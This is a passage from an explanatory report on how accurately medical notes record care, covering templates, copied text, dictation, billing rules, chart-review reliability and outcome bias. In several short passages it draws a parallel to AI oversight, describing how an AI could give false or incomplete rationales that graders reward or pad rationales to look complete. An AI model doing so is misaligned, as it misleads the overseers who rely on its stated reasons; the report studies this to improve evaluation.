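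Every patient in the study had a finding that a normal template would get wrong, so the 24.4% does not estimate the error rate in ordinary notes. For a patient with a healthy heart, the template would be right even if the physician never listened. Yadav's method would count that entry as correct, but Berdahl and colleagues, who watched the examinations, would count it as unsupported.

Ready-made or copied text is the most likely explanation for the inaccuracies in the electronic notes, because a physician writing by hand has little reason to describe a missing leg as normal. But Yadav and colleagues did not show that templates were the cause. According to Fierce Healthcare, they surmised that templates, stored phrases and copied notes were to blame, and that a lack of time explained the omissions in the paper notes. The electronic notes also came from the system's first year, when physicians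 were still getting used to it.

### Copying forward

Copying can make a mistake a lasting part of the record. *Sloppy and Paste* (Hirschtick, 2012) describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. His record listed a history of "PE", which the physician took to mean pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. After tests ruled out a heart problem, the physician ordered a CT scan to look for another clot. The patient said he had never had a pulmonary embolism.

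The physician searched the record and found that the letters first appeared nearly a decade earlier, when they clearly meant "physical examination". Someone had probably pasted them under "past medical history", where they looked like a diagnosis. Later authors copied the entry forward, and it also reached the problem list, the running list of the patient's diagnoses. By the time the patient had chest pain, years of notes listed a past embolism because of the same mistake.

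The physician corrected the record, and the patient came to no harm. Hirschtick worries that a later author could still copy the diagnosis back into the record from an older note. The published story also changed when it was retold. In the original, the physician orders the scan, but in Dean (2018), *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, the patient receives it.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) made the largest count of duplicated text, in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*. They analysed 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system and marked as duplicate any run of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. Half of the words (50.1%) were duplicates, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. About 46% of the duplicated text came from a different author's note, so the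 person repeating a statement often had no memory of the event it described.

Most duplicated text is probably not false. For example, an operation from 1998 remains part of the patient's history, and repeated template wording also counts as duplication. Steinkamp and colleagues see copying as a rational response to software that requires a new document for every encounter, because clinicians may not read an important fact left in an old note.

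*Writing Practices Associated With Electronic Progress Notes* (Payne, Keller and colleagues, 2021) found that the median daily note at two University of Washington hospitals was 66% similar to the previous day's note. A physician reviewed 88 pairs of consecutive notes and judged that copied text posed a minimal risk or some risk to patients in 23 of them (26%), and a major risk in none. One note listed an operation for "today" that surgeons had performed the day before. Another still listed a planned MRI scan that the patient had already had.

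### Delay, dictation and delegation

A clinician who writes a note hours after the visit has to rely on memory, and a template will fill in whatever she has forgotten. This could plausibly cause errors, but there is little evidence that it does. Payne and colleagues found that clinicians signed 29% of daily notes after 4 p.m., some as late as 10 p.m., but did not test whether the late notes were less accurate. They did find that fewer people read the late notes, so a fact recorded in the evening may not reach the colleagues who needed it that day.

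Dictation is faster than typing, but speech recognition software can transcribe words incorrectly. *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (Zhou, Blackley and colleagues, 2018) followed 217 dictated notes through three stages. Software transcribed the audio, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician reviewed and signed it. The researchers checked each version against the audio and called an error clinically significant if it could plausibly affect the patient's future care.

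| Version of the note | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error |
|---|---|---|
| Software transcript | 7.4 | 63.6% |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% |
| Signed by the physician | 0.3 | 7.8% |

In one transcript, the software inserted "no" before a blockage of the bile duct. In another, it cut a list of four allergies to one. Transcriptionists removed most of the errors, and physicians then reduced the number of clinically significant ones from 41 to 21. But in one signed note, neither the transcriptionist nor the physician had restored the missing words "as needed" to an instruction for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller.

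Many physicians now dictate straight into the record without a transcriptionist. The newsletter Patient Safety Solutions describes a 2016 study by Goss of 100 emergency department notes that physicians produced with speech recognition. Of the notes, 71% contained errors and 15% had at least one critical error. Zhou's figures also leave out a more basic problem, false statements in the dictation itself, because they measure accuracy against the dictation rather than the visit. If a physician dictates that she tested the reflexes when she didn't, a perfect transcript of that statement counts as accurate.

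Physicians can also have someone else write their notes. A 2016 US law allows them to delegate notes to a scribe if they review, verify and sign them, according to Miller, Biro and colleagues (2024) in *Documenting Diagnosis*. *The One Note System* reports that, since 2018, CMS has also let clinicians verify a medical student's note instead of writing their own. Both rules depend on the signer checking the note.

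*Copy and Paste* (Hersh, 2007) discusses a case in which doctors kept copying a treatment plan without checking that it had been carried out. An intern admitted a 77-year-old woman with ovarian cancer and wrote that she would receive heparin, a drug that prevents clots, but never ordered it. Another team took over the next day, and its intern copied the plan. The same text went into the notes on four consecutive days, signed by a resident and the attending physician, the senior doctor in charge. Two days after going home, the patient returned with a pulmonary embolism. Nobody had discovered until then that she never received the drug, because nobody had compared the notes with the medication record.

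In Yadav's study, junior doctors wrote better notes than senior ones. Residents recorded findings inaccurately 5.3% of the time, compared with 17.3% for attending physicians, and omitted fewer findings (16.8% against 33.9%). In the heparin case, two more senior doctors signed a statement that they could have disproved by checking the medication record. Hirschtick suspects that clicking to sign feels less like taking responsibility than signing by hand did, though he offers no data. A clinician who uses an AI scribe is in the same position, since she signs an account she did not write.

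### What the billing rules rewarded

Under the US billing guidelines of 1995 and 1997, payment for a visit depended partly on how much history and examination the note recorded. Emergency physicians memorized the targets and built their templates around them, according to New York ACEP, a state chapter of the American College of Emergency Physicians. The targets were at least four details of the present illness, ten systems in the review of systems, two items of past, family or social history, and eight items of physical examination.

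A physician who had asked about four systems could reach ten by inserting a line of template text, and the unsupported entries counted as much as true ones. Advice to stop smoking did not count towards any of these targets. The rules therefore encouraged the two faults that observers found, too many routine negatives and too little counselling. Training could similarly encourage an AI to give false or incomplete reasons for its decisions if it rewards reasons that people like to read, whether or not they are the real ones.

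*Electronic Health Records* (2019) points out that the rules also influenced the structure of the record software. Rule and colleagues allowed for factors such as the year and the author's experience, and found that notes for level 4 visits at Oregon were 27.9% longer than notes for level 3 visits. The difference is consistent with padding, but patients at level 4 also tend to have more complicated problems, which take more words to describe.

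Billing is only one cause. *Addressing Note Bloat* (2025) also attributes long notes to fear of malpractice suits and to the record software. US payment rules also can't explain why British general practitioners and Australian interns left so much out.

CMS stopped basing payment on the history and examination in January 2021 for office visits and in 2023 for emergency department visits. The 2023 guidelines encourage emergency physicians to include in their notes only what they consider medically relevant, according to *Evaluating Billing Code Distributions in the Emergency Department*.

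### What happened to notes afterwards

In *Two Years After Coding Changes Sought to Decrease Documentation, Notes Remain ‘Bloated’*, Bartelt, Joyce and colleagues (2023) examined 1.7 billion outpatient notes in software made by Epic, which also published the study. The average note grew by 8.1% between May 2020 and April 2023, although about 40% of clinicians shortened theirs. Organisations whose notes grew also copied and pasted more. The average time spent writing a note fell from 5.4 to 4.8 minutes, but Butler, who co-wrote the study, told the Journal of AHIMA that this might have been a fluke.

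Other studies found small effects or none. An early analysis found no effect on documentation or time spent in the record, according to Penn LDI, a health economics institute. *Physician Electronic Health Record Use*, which covered 18,392 physicians, found that average documentation time per visit eventually fell by 7 to 16 seconds, depending on the specialty.

In *Primary Care Physician Perceptions of the Impact of CMS E/M Coding Changes* (Maisel, Thombley and colleagues, 2025), 84% of 87 primary care physicians in San Francisco nevertheless reported putting less time and effort into the review of systems. But in software logs for 64 of them, documentation time fell by only about a minute per visit, from 31.5 minutes. Physicians who reported more relief had not saved more time. The physicians surveyed may have stopped worrying about how many systems they documented while leaving the template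 in place, or they may have moved the effort to other parts of the note. We can't tell which from the survey.

One hospital system did make its emergency notes much shorter, but it redesigned its templates at the same time as the 2023 billing rules took effect, so we can't tell how much the rules contributed. According to EB Medicine, the system replaced patients' past histories and test results with links and made some sections optional. Six months later, the average note was 872 words shorter, though clinicians spent as long as before on documentation.

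None of these studies measured accuracy. *“Copy and Paste” Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*, a commentary published on the US government patient safety site PSNet, finds little systematic data on the quality of notes before and after the reform, and no agreement on how to define a good note.

Shortening a note makes it more accurate only if it removes a larger share of the unsupported statements than of the true ones. Suppose a note has 20 statements, four of them unsupported, and the physician deletes ten at random. On average, two of the remaining ten will be unsupported, so the share stays at 20%, and she will have deleted eight true statements, some of which a colleague may need. Removing a default examination from a template might well make notes more accurate, but someone would have to compare notes with recordings before and after the change to find out.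 Berdahl and colleagues finished their observations in 2018, before either reform.

### Falsification or uncorrected text?

A note can be identical whether a physician knowingly recorded a lung examination she skipped or forgot to delete the words "lungs clear" already in the note. A recording of the visit can show that she didn't listen to the lungs, but not what she believed when she signed. Whether the false statement was deliberate matters a great deal in a fraud investigation, but much less to the next clinician, who will be misled either way.

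Steinkamp and colleagues argue that duplication is too common to blame on individuals behaving badly. They are right that copying is normal practice, but we can infer little from that about whether a particular physician knew the text she copied was false. Dishonesty can also become common when many physicians face the same incentive.

Software logs could help narrow down why a note contains a false sentence. The records that Rule and colleagues used show how many characters of a note someone typed, copied or inserted from a template. If an auditor could trace a single false sentence this way and found that the physician had typed it, the auditor could rule out a leftover default, though the physician might still have misremembered the visit. A false sentence that came from a template is not necessarily an honest mistake, since a physician can insert a template knowing that part of it is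 untrue.

In a PSNet commentary, the physician Scott MacDonald accepts copied or template text for a stable patient if the author reviews it before signing. He calls inaccurate accounts of a patient's condition "always unethical" and says they may amount to billing fraud, especially when the physician claims a more thorough examination than she performed. But he points out that checking pasted text can take longer than writing up the examination from scratch, which gives busy physicians a reason to skip the check.

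### Which errors reached patients?

The most serious case that PSNet describes involves both an omission and a false statement. A 38-year-old man was in hospital after a motorcycle crash. On day 6, a radiologist reported a small amount of blood or fluid near the spinal cord in his neck, but none of the progress notes mentioned this finding. From day 5 to day 10, the team's notes repeated the examination from an earlier note unchanged, including the phrase "moves all extremities". On day 9, a nurse recorded that he could not move his legs and that the team was aware. He did not have the repeat scan until day 13, when it showed a large collection of blood pressing on the spinal cord. Six months later, he was still almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck.

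It is unclear how much the notes contributed. They may have hidden his decline from other staff, or they may just be a sign that the team had stopped examining him. MacDonald also says the nurse may have told the wrong team or told nobody. Similarly, in the heparin case, the missing order came first, and the copied notes made it harder to notice.

The link is clearer in a case from *Copy and Paste Risk*, published by CRICO, the malpractice insurer for Harvard's medical institutions. A podiatrist treated an 85-year-old woman's blister by putting her in a special boot. His note, identical to one from five years earlier, said that she "walks regularly", but she had since become unsteady and needed a cane. She fell on the way to her car and broke bones in her back, then developed pneumonia in hospital and died. The podiatrist had relied on the outdated statement when he chose the boot, and CRICO's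 claims manager thinks that accurate information might have led him to delay or avoid it.

Cases like these show that errors in notes can harm patients, but not how often they do. CRICO reports that copying is rarely a factor in malpractice claims. When it is, the case is about 18% more likely to end in a payment than other cases involving electronic records. This may be because the copying did more harm, or because a copied note is hard to defend in front of a jury. Claims also leave out injured patients who never sued. Patient Safety Solutions' *The Copy and Paste ETTO* (2017) cites a review by ECRI, a patient safety organisation, that found few studies of harm from copying; most of the examples came from individual cases.

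Rule and colleagues did not link longer notes to patients' outcomes, and Zhou and colleagues counted errors that could affect care without checking whether any had. Payne and colleagues found no major risks in the 88 pairs of notes they reviewed, but this is only mildly reassuring. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, or roughly 150 of the 4,938 notes they collected.

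## What can a reviewer find from the written record alone?

Hospitals, payers and courts seldom have a recording of a visit, so they usually judge care by reading the notes. Hrisos and colleagues explain that direct observation is intrusive and expensive, which makes it hard to use outside small studies. Chart review is much easier because the notes already exist, but the reviewer has to judge the visit from an account she can't check.

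### Checklists, expert judgment and agreement

Chart review takes two main forms. In explicit review, the reviewer answers a fixed list of questions, such as whether the chart gives the time a stroke patient arrived. In implicit review, an experienced clinician reads the chart and decides whether the care was good. Some methods combine the two. Dharmar, Marcin and colleagues (2007), in *A new implicit review instrument for measuring quality of care*, had two specialists rate the emergency care of children on a seven-point scale for items such as how the physician gathered information and planned treatment. The specialists were given the items to consider but decided for themselves what counted as good.

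Two reviewers can agree often by luck, so researchers usually report kappa, a statistic that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers each approve 90% of charts at random, they will both approve 81% and both reject 1%, so they will agree on 82% without reading any of them. Kappa adjusts for this chance agreement, with 0 meaning no more agreement than chance and 1 meaning perfect agreement. If the reviewers agree on 85% of the charts, kappa is 0.03/0.18, or about 0.17.

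Reviewers often fail to reach high agreement on checklist questions, even though they only have to find a fact on the page. *Inter-rater reliability of data elements from a prototype* tested a stroke registry that reviewers filled in from patients' charts. Among the items about emergency treatment with a clot-dissolving drug, only two reached a kappa of 0.75: whether the first brain scan showed bleeding, and whether the patient did not get the drug because too much time had passed. Kappa was below 0.40 for whether the chart gave the time of that scan and whether anyone had consulted the stroke team. A chart may contain several times for one event, or a time without a clear label, so even deciding whether a fact is present can take judgment.

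Expert reviewers did better in *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), where 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more than chance would predict on whether the care was appropriate and whether someone had made an error. But agreement well above chance can still be too low for a hospital to rely on one reviewer's verdict.

Physicians barely agreed when they had to find faults in someone's reasoning. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, asked 37 physicians to read eight accounts of how a patient was diagnosed and pick out the cognitive biases from a list. The agreement scores for individual biases ranged from 0.000 to 0.044. Of all the research on chart review, this experiment is closest to grading an AI's rationale, because the physicians judged the quality of reasoning from a written account of it.

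Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Two people who read "lungs clear" will both credit the clinician with listening to the lungs, whether or not she did. Reviewers' findings also depend on how strict a standard they apply. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) replaced a strict instruction to AI reviewers with a lenient one, and the share of suspected errors that the reviewers upheld rose from 9.3% to 79.0%.

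### A scale for the quality of notes

Researchers often rate notes with the PDQI-9, which has nine items: up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organized, comprehensible, succinct, synthesized and internally consistent. A "synthesized" note shows that the author understood the patient's condition and could plan the care. They score each item from 1 to 5, so the total runs from 9 to 45.

A reader can judge from the text alone whether a note is organized or contradicts itself. But the scale defines an accurate note as one that is true and free of incorrect information, and a reader who wasn't at the visit can't tell whether a note meets that definition.

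The scale's developers reported good reliability in *Assessing Electronic Note Quality Using the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9)* (accepted 2012). Thirty-one physicians rated admission notes, progress notes and discharge summaries, and the intraclass correlation was 0.83, meaning that roughly 83% of the variation in scores reflected differences between the notes rather than between the raters.

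A 2017 study by Walker and colleagues at an emergency department in Melbourne found a very different result. Fox and colleagues cite it as a reason to doubt the scale. Two staff members rated each of about 220 notes, and their total scores correlated at only 0.07. One note received 18 points from the first rater and 41 from the second. All nine raters also scored the same four notes, which the researchers had picked as examples of good and poor quality, and the scores did not differ significantly between the notes.

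Scores on the nine items were nevertheless correlated, which suggests that each rater formed a general impression of the note and scored every item to match it. One rater gave every note a 4 for accuracy, objecting that nobody could assess it without having been at the consultation.

These raters had no training in the scale and spent two to four minutes on each note. The developers' raters had taken seven to ten minutes and could see the patient's whole history. Training and more time might bring agreement closer to the developers' figure, but they would not solve the problem identified by the rater who gave the 4s.

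High agreement on the PDQI-9 can also be misleading. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of raters used a modified version to score notes drafted by an AI scribe. On every item, their scores were within one point of each other for at least 96% of the notes, but the intraclass correlations ranged from −0.07 to 0.35. This can happen when nearly every note gets a 4 or a 5, because the two groups' scores are then seldom far apart, even if a 4 from one group doesn't predict a 4 from the other. For the item "free from hallucination", meaning that the software made nothing up, the groups gave identical scores to about three quarters of the notes, but kappa was zero.

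Even reviewers who can check a note against a transcript may score it generously. In *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, reviewers with visit transcripts gave the notes an average of 4.0 out of 5 for accuracy, although nearly half contained statements that the transcripts did not support.

### Reviewers who know how the case ended

Chart reviewers often know what happened to the patient, because a bad outcome is a common reason for reviewing the chart. *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) tested whether knowing the outcome affects reviewers' judgments. The researchers wrote two versions of each of 21 cases in which anaesthesia had harmed a patient, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They asked 112 anaesthesiologists, who did not know the study's purpose,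 to judge the care.

Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases.

Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, added a group of reviewers who did not learn the outcome. The researchers sent four cases to 191 Dutch physicians, mostly in emergency medicine. The care ranged from excellent to poor by a standard set in advance. The outcome made no difference to the ratings of the excellent care, which was for a patient with a headache, but it changed the share of physicians who called the care adequate in the other three cases.

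| Case and quality of care | Told of a bad outcome | Told nothing | Told of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain (good care) | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma (below average care) | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain (poor care) | 5% | 8% | 24% |

A bad outcome led many physicians to judge good care inadequate, and a good outcome led some to judge poor care adequate. The cases came from an earlier American study by Gupta. *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* reports that good outcomes in that study raised ratings more than bad ones lowered them. The Dutch figures suggest that which effect is larger depends on the quality of the care, because a good outcome can't raise approval much when 84% of physicians already approve, and a bad outcome can't lower it much when only 8% do.

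Knowing the outcome also changed what physicians thought was foreseeable. Those who learned that the patient with abdominal pain did badly estimated the chance of a bad outcome at 32% on average, compared with 15% among those who were not told the outcome.

Reviewers may not notice that a case's outcome is affecting their judgment. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, asked 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners to grade a trainee's diagnostic reasoning in six invented cases. In one case, the trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lungs. The trainee made the same oversight in both versions of the case, but the patient recovered in one and turned out to have a clot in the other.

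Across the six cases, supervisors gave the reasoning an average of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one. The Dutch pass mark is 6, so the same reasoning passed on average only when the outcome was good. Yet 97% of the supervisors' comments concerned the diagnostic process, so someone who read only those comments would probably think the supervisors had judged the reasoning on its merits. Grading the case again after writing the comments made no difference, and van Sassen and colleagues report that warning reviewers about the bias has not worked either.

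The physicians in the experiment by Zwaan and colleagues also found more biases when a case's ending implied a wrong diagnosis, an average of 3.45 per case compared with 1.75 when it implied a right one.

It is sometimes reasonable to take the outcome into account, because in a real case a bad outcome may be a clue that the clinician did something wrong and left it out of the note. The outcome provided no such evidence in these experiments, since both versions described the same care.

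### Grading an AI's reasons after seeing the answer

Like these reviewers, someone who grades an AI's rationales while knowing which answers were right may excuse poor reasons for a right answer and find fault with good reasons for a wrong one. The grades may then make the rationales look informative when they are not.

Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, and its rationales are equally good for right and wrong answers. Graders who know which answers were right pass 88% of the rationales for right answers and 44% of those for wrong ones, the same rates as in the Dutch abdominal pain case. Of the about 79 rationales that pass, 89% accompany a right answer, compared with 46% of the about 21 that fail. An auditor would conclude that a good rationale is a sign of a correct answer, but the whole difference came from the graders knowing which answers were right.

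A wrong answer can justify looking harder for a bad step, though sound reasoning from incomplete evidence will sometimes miss a diagnosis. A wrong answer is much weaker evidence that the rationale is unfaithful. The system that sent a patient home because she was under 60 accurately reported its reason, even though the reason was bad.

An auditor can avoid some of this by not telling the graders which answers were right. That will work less well with expert graders, who can often tell for themselves.

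In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how well people find faults in AI reasoning. They showed each of 800 online workers a picture, a short description of a situation, and an AI's step-by-step judgment of whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound. In others, the researchers had removed an important step, inserted a contradiction or invented a detail.

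| Explanation | Participants who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| Missing step | 39.4% |
| Contradiction | 69.0% |
| Invented detail | 66.3% |

Missing steps were the hardest to find, and some of the 39.4% were probably lucky guesses, given how many people reported errors in sound explanations. When the AI's verdict differed from the benchmark's answer, participants reported more errors, even in sound explanations. Some may have treated a verdict they disliked as proof of bad reasoning. Confident wording made people less likely to report an error.

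The participants were judging moral questions, not medical ones, and clinicians may read more carefully. But the participants could check an invented detail against the picture, while someone reviewing a clinical note has nothing to check "lungs clear" against.

Explanations can mislead AI graders too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested how 14 AI models judged answers with and without explanations. Plausible explanations made most of the models less likely to reject both right and wrong answers, and did not clearly make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Empty text in the form of an explanation slightly increased rejections, so the models seem to have responded to content that supported the particular answer. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, hardly changed their standard for rejecting answers.

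### Ticked boxes in the operating room

A surgical safety checklist requires the team to pause before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. At each pause they confirm items such as the patient's identity and the planned operation, and someone records that they did so. A reviewer who relies on that record is trusting that the team actually made every check recorded as done.

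*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* compared the ticks in electronic records with video of 45 planned gynaecological operations. The teams made the first two checklist pauses in every operation and the third in 80% of them. But the video showed them completing only 47% of the checklist items, while the records showed 89% as complete. If both percentages cover the same items, at least 42 of every 100 items were ticked without a visible check, which is nearly half of all the ticks. The study covered only one operating room. Staff may also have confirmed some items silently, though that seems unlikely to explain a gap this large.

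*Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard*, an ethnography of a Canadian teaching hospital, suggests one way that records come to differ from what staff did. The hospital based its reports on a separate compliance form rather than the checklist itself. Staff can complete such a form even if the team has not gone through the checklist properly.

Other hospitals have overestimated their use of checklists. Hospitals in Colorado reported that using one was standard practice, but when Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues made 854 direct observations at ten of them, they found that compliance fell short and varied by surgical specialty (*Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, 2015). At a children's hospital, Levy, Senter and Hawkins found poor adherence to individual items, which they blamed on how the hospital had introduced the checklist (*Implementing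 a surgical checklist*, 2012).

False ticks might help explain a disappointing result from Ontario, which publishes each hospital's compliance. Patient Safety Solutions' *Another Success for the Safe Surgery Checklist* (2017) describes a study by Urbach of more than 100 Ontario hospitals, nearly all of which reported compliance above 90%. After hospitals introduced the checklist, the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82% and the 30-day death rate from 0.71% to 0.65%, but neither change was statistically significant. A reviewer can't tell from the compliance figures whether teams ticked boxes without doing the checks or the checks did little to prevent harm.

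### Co-signatures and lessons in note-writing

A co-signature makes a second person responsible for a note, but it gives the co-signer no new information about the visit. If she examined the patient too, she can compare the note with what she remembers. Otherwise she can only read it, as a chart reviewer would. In the heparin case, two senior doctors signed a copied plan that nobody had carried out.

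Signers seem to catch more errors when they were present and the errors are easy to recognise. In Zhou's study of dictation, physicians checking a record of their own words removed about half of the clinically significant errors that the transcriptionists had left.

The Melbourne emergency department required physicians to verify notes written by human scribes and add a statement about the scribe's involvement. Raters reported omissions in 42% of these notes and in 43% of the notes physicians wrote alone. This is weak evidence about the value of the statement, because the two raters agreed on whether a note had omissions only 55% of the time. If each rater reported omissions at the rates above, they would agree about 51% of the time by chance.

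Teaching clinicians to write better notes has had disappointing results too. According to *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*, Fanucchi and Conigliaro found that a lecture and individual feedback on progress notes did not improve the quality of documentation. That would make sense if many errors come from templates, copying and lack of time, since clinicians return from the lecture to the same software and the same number of patients. But a study can miss a real improvement if its raters agree with each other as poorly as those in Melbourne did.

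The same paper contrasts this with a study by Habtamu and colleagues, in which simulation and role play made primary care clinicians better at detecting depression. Clinicians use this skill during the visit, so the study doesn't show that similar training would make their notes more accurate.

### What a careful reader can catch

One argument for chart review is that an easy check on every patient is worth more than a perfect check on a few dozen. A researcher with a camera might study 50 visits, while a hospital can search all its notes for missing allergies or follow-up plans. This kind of review finds real problems. The Melbourne raters judged that more than 90% of the notes held enough information for someone else to manage the patient. They judged the others inadequate because test results or the plan for what would happen next were missing.

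Careful readers can also find contradictions. The physician who compared consecutive notes for Payne and colleagues noticed that a note listed an operation for "today" that had taken place the day before. Yadav and colleagues found notes that reported normal leg examinations for amputees. They could find these contradictions without recording any visits because the amputations appeared elsewhere in the record.

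These errors all leave a trace in the text. The table applies this to the invented patient with calf pain and to the AI that recommended an ultrasound.

| Fault | In the clinician's note | In the AI's rationale | Can a reader find it from the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing element | No plan | No reason for doubting a muscle strain | Yes, if she knows what to look for |
| Contradiction | Calf "swollen" in one line and "normal" in another | Reasons to suspect a clot, then advice that no scan is needed | Usually |
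| Unmentioned fact | The mother's blood clot | The nurse's "?clot", which changed the answer | No |
| Statement that fits but is wrong | "Lungs clear", though nobody listened | The flight, cited as a reason though it made no difference | No |

A rationale is easier to check than a note in one respect. If it cites a flight that the patient never took, a reader who has the AI's input can see that the input doesn't mention one. She would still need a removal test to learn whether a real flight affected the answer.

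Better software can make errors harder to find for a reviewer who has only the written record. When Yadav's hospital moved from paper to electronic notes, omissions fell but inaccurate entries rose. A reviewer who scored each note on its own for completeness would have recorded a large improvement. An AI system could improve its score in the same way if its developers rewarded it for rationales that look complete.

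## Which checks against independent evidence have worked in medicine?

To find out whether a clinician listened to the lungs, a reviewer needs evidence from outside the note, such as a recording or the patient's account. Hospitals and researchers have tried such checks on visits, drug lists, operations and clinical trials.

Many studies show only that a check finds errors. Clinicians may not make fewer errors as a result, and even if they do, their patients may not become healthier, so it matters what each study measured.

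### How much does feedback usually help?

Several of these checks end with someone telling clinicians how they did. *Audit and feedback* (2026), a systematic review by the health research organisation Cochrane, includes 292 randomized trials in which someone measured clinicians' performance against a standard and gave them the results. In the 177 trials that compared feedback with no feedback on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient got the recommended drug, the median gain was 2.7 percentage points. If half of patients would otherwise get the right drug, that gain would raise the share to about 53%. At least a quarter of the 558 outcomes did not improve. The average gain, weighted towards larger trials, was 6.2 points.

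Feedback seemed to work better when clinicians had more room to improve. It also seemed to work better when it covered an individual clinician instead of a team, compared that clinician with top performers and included a plan for improvement. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. These patterns come from comparing different trials, so other differences between the trials might explain them.

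Nearly half of the trials targeted prescribing, and about a third targeted test orders. Prescriptions and test orders usually appear in the record regardless of what the clinician writes in her note, so the Cochrane figures may be a poor guide to activities that notes capture badly, such as counselling. Most of the trials also combined feedback with another intervention, usually education.

### Actors and recordings

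Saul Weiner, whose team compared notes with hidden recordings, has worked with Alan Schwartz on using recordings to improve care. *Impact of Unannounced Standardized Patient Audit and Feedback on Care* (Schwartz, Peskin and colleagues, 2020) describes a project with 59 clinicians at 22 primary care practices in New Jersey. Actors with hidden recorders posed as patients and visited each clinician twice. Each clinician then received a coaching call and a report on how often they had followed guidelines and how often their notes matched the recordings. Two more actors visited afterwards.

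| Expected action | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gave evidence-based help to stop smoking | 24% | 58% |
| Identified depression | 52% | 70% |
| Managed back pain without opioids | 74% | 84% |
| Found out why the patient was not taking diabetes drugs | 59% | 60% |
| Identified reluctance to have cancer screening | 39% | 34% |
| All expected actions | 46% | 56% |

The overall gain of 10 points is larger than Cochrane's average, but the evidence is weaker than a randomized trial would provide. Every clinician was meant to get feedback, so the researchers could not tell how much performance would have changed without it. The clinicians had volunteered and knew that actors were coming. They may also have learned what the test covered, since every case called for depression screening and a clinician whose report showed that she had skipped it would know to do it next time.

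The clinicians' notes improved less than their care. Before feedback, they documented tasks they had not performed 18% of the time, and afterwards 16%. Even this small drop may not mean that they wrote more carefully, because a clinician who performs more tasks has fewer chances to record one falsely. Suppose the percentages are shares of all tasks, and clinicians skipped 54% of tasks before feedback and 44% afterwards, as on the actors' checklists. Then they falsely recorded 33% of the skipped tasks before feedback (18 of 54) and 36% afterwards (16 of 44). This calculation is rough, because the checklists and the comparison of notes with recordings did not cover exactly the same items, but it gives little reason to think that feedback made clinicians less likely to document tasks they had skipped.

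To see whether real patients' care had changed, Schwartz and colleagues compared insurance claims from these practices with claims from similar ones. Nine months after the baseline period, costs per visit had risen less for diabetes and depression, but more for back pain, cancer screening and smoking. The researchers' interpretation is that clinicians were applying what they had learned from the actors. However, the clinicians had not improved at dealing with actors who didn't take their diabetes drugs or were reluctant to be screened, so this explanation is unconvincing for diabetes and cancer screening. Claims also measure spending rather than health. Two extra actor visits with feedback and coaching cost about $700 per clinician, before overheads.

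Real patients can collect recordings for less. *Evaluation of a Patient-Collected Audio Audit and Feedback Quality Improvement Program* (Weiner, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) describes six Veterans Affairs medical centres where volunteer patients carried a recorder into their appointments. Most centres let them hide it. Trained coders listened for signs that something in the patient's life was interfering with treatment, then noted whether the clinician asked about it and adjusted the plan.

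In one example from the research, a patient's diabetes gets worse because he cannot afford his insulin. A clinician who doesn't ask whether he can afford it may raise the dose, and her note will look reasonable.

The patients made 4,496 recordings of visits to 666 clinicians, who then discussed anonymous examples at their regular meetings. Clinicians addressed 67% of the relevant life problems before feedback and 72% afterwards, a gain close to Cochrane's average. They did no better when the patient revealed the recorder, so knowing about the recording probably made little difference.

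When the clinician had addressed the problem, 73% of the warning signs improved within four to six months, compared with 46% when she had not. The coders who judged the outcomes did not know which group a patient belonged to. But clinicians may find it easier to address problems that are easier to solve, so the plan may not account for the whole difference.

Hospitalization rates fell from 19.0% at baseline to 16.5% among patients whose clinicians received the more intensive feedback. This is the study's most impressive result and the hardest to believe. Weiner and colleagues estimate that the drop avoided 987 hospital stays and saved $25.2 million, while the programme cost $337,242, or about $75 per recording. Emergency department visits did not change.

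The measured change in care seems too small to explain this. The recordings contained about 66 life problems per 100 visits, so a gain of five points means clinicians addressed three or four more of them per 100 visits. Even if addressing a problem caused the whole difference between 46% and 73%, only about one more problem per 100 visits would have improved. Many of those improvements were things like a kept appointment or a lower blood pressure reading. Feedback may have changed care in ways the coders did not measure. But clinics moved to more intensive feedback over time, and the hospitalization analysis adjusted for the clinic and the patients' characteristics, apparently not for time. A general decline in hospital stays could therefore look like an effect of the programme.

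### Patients who read their own notes

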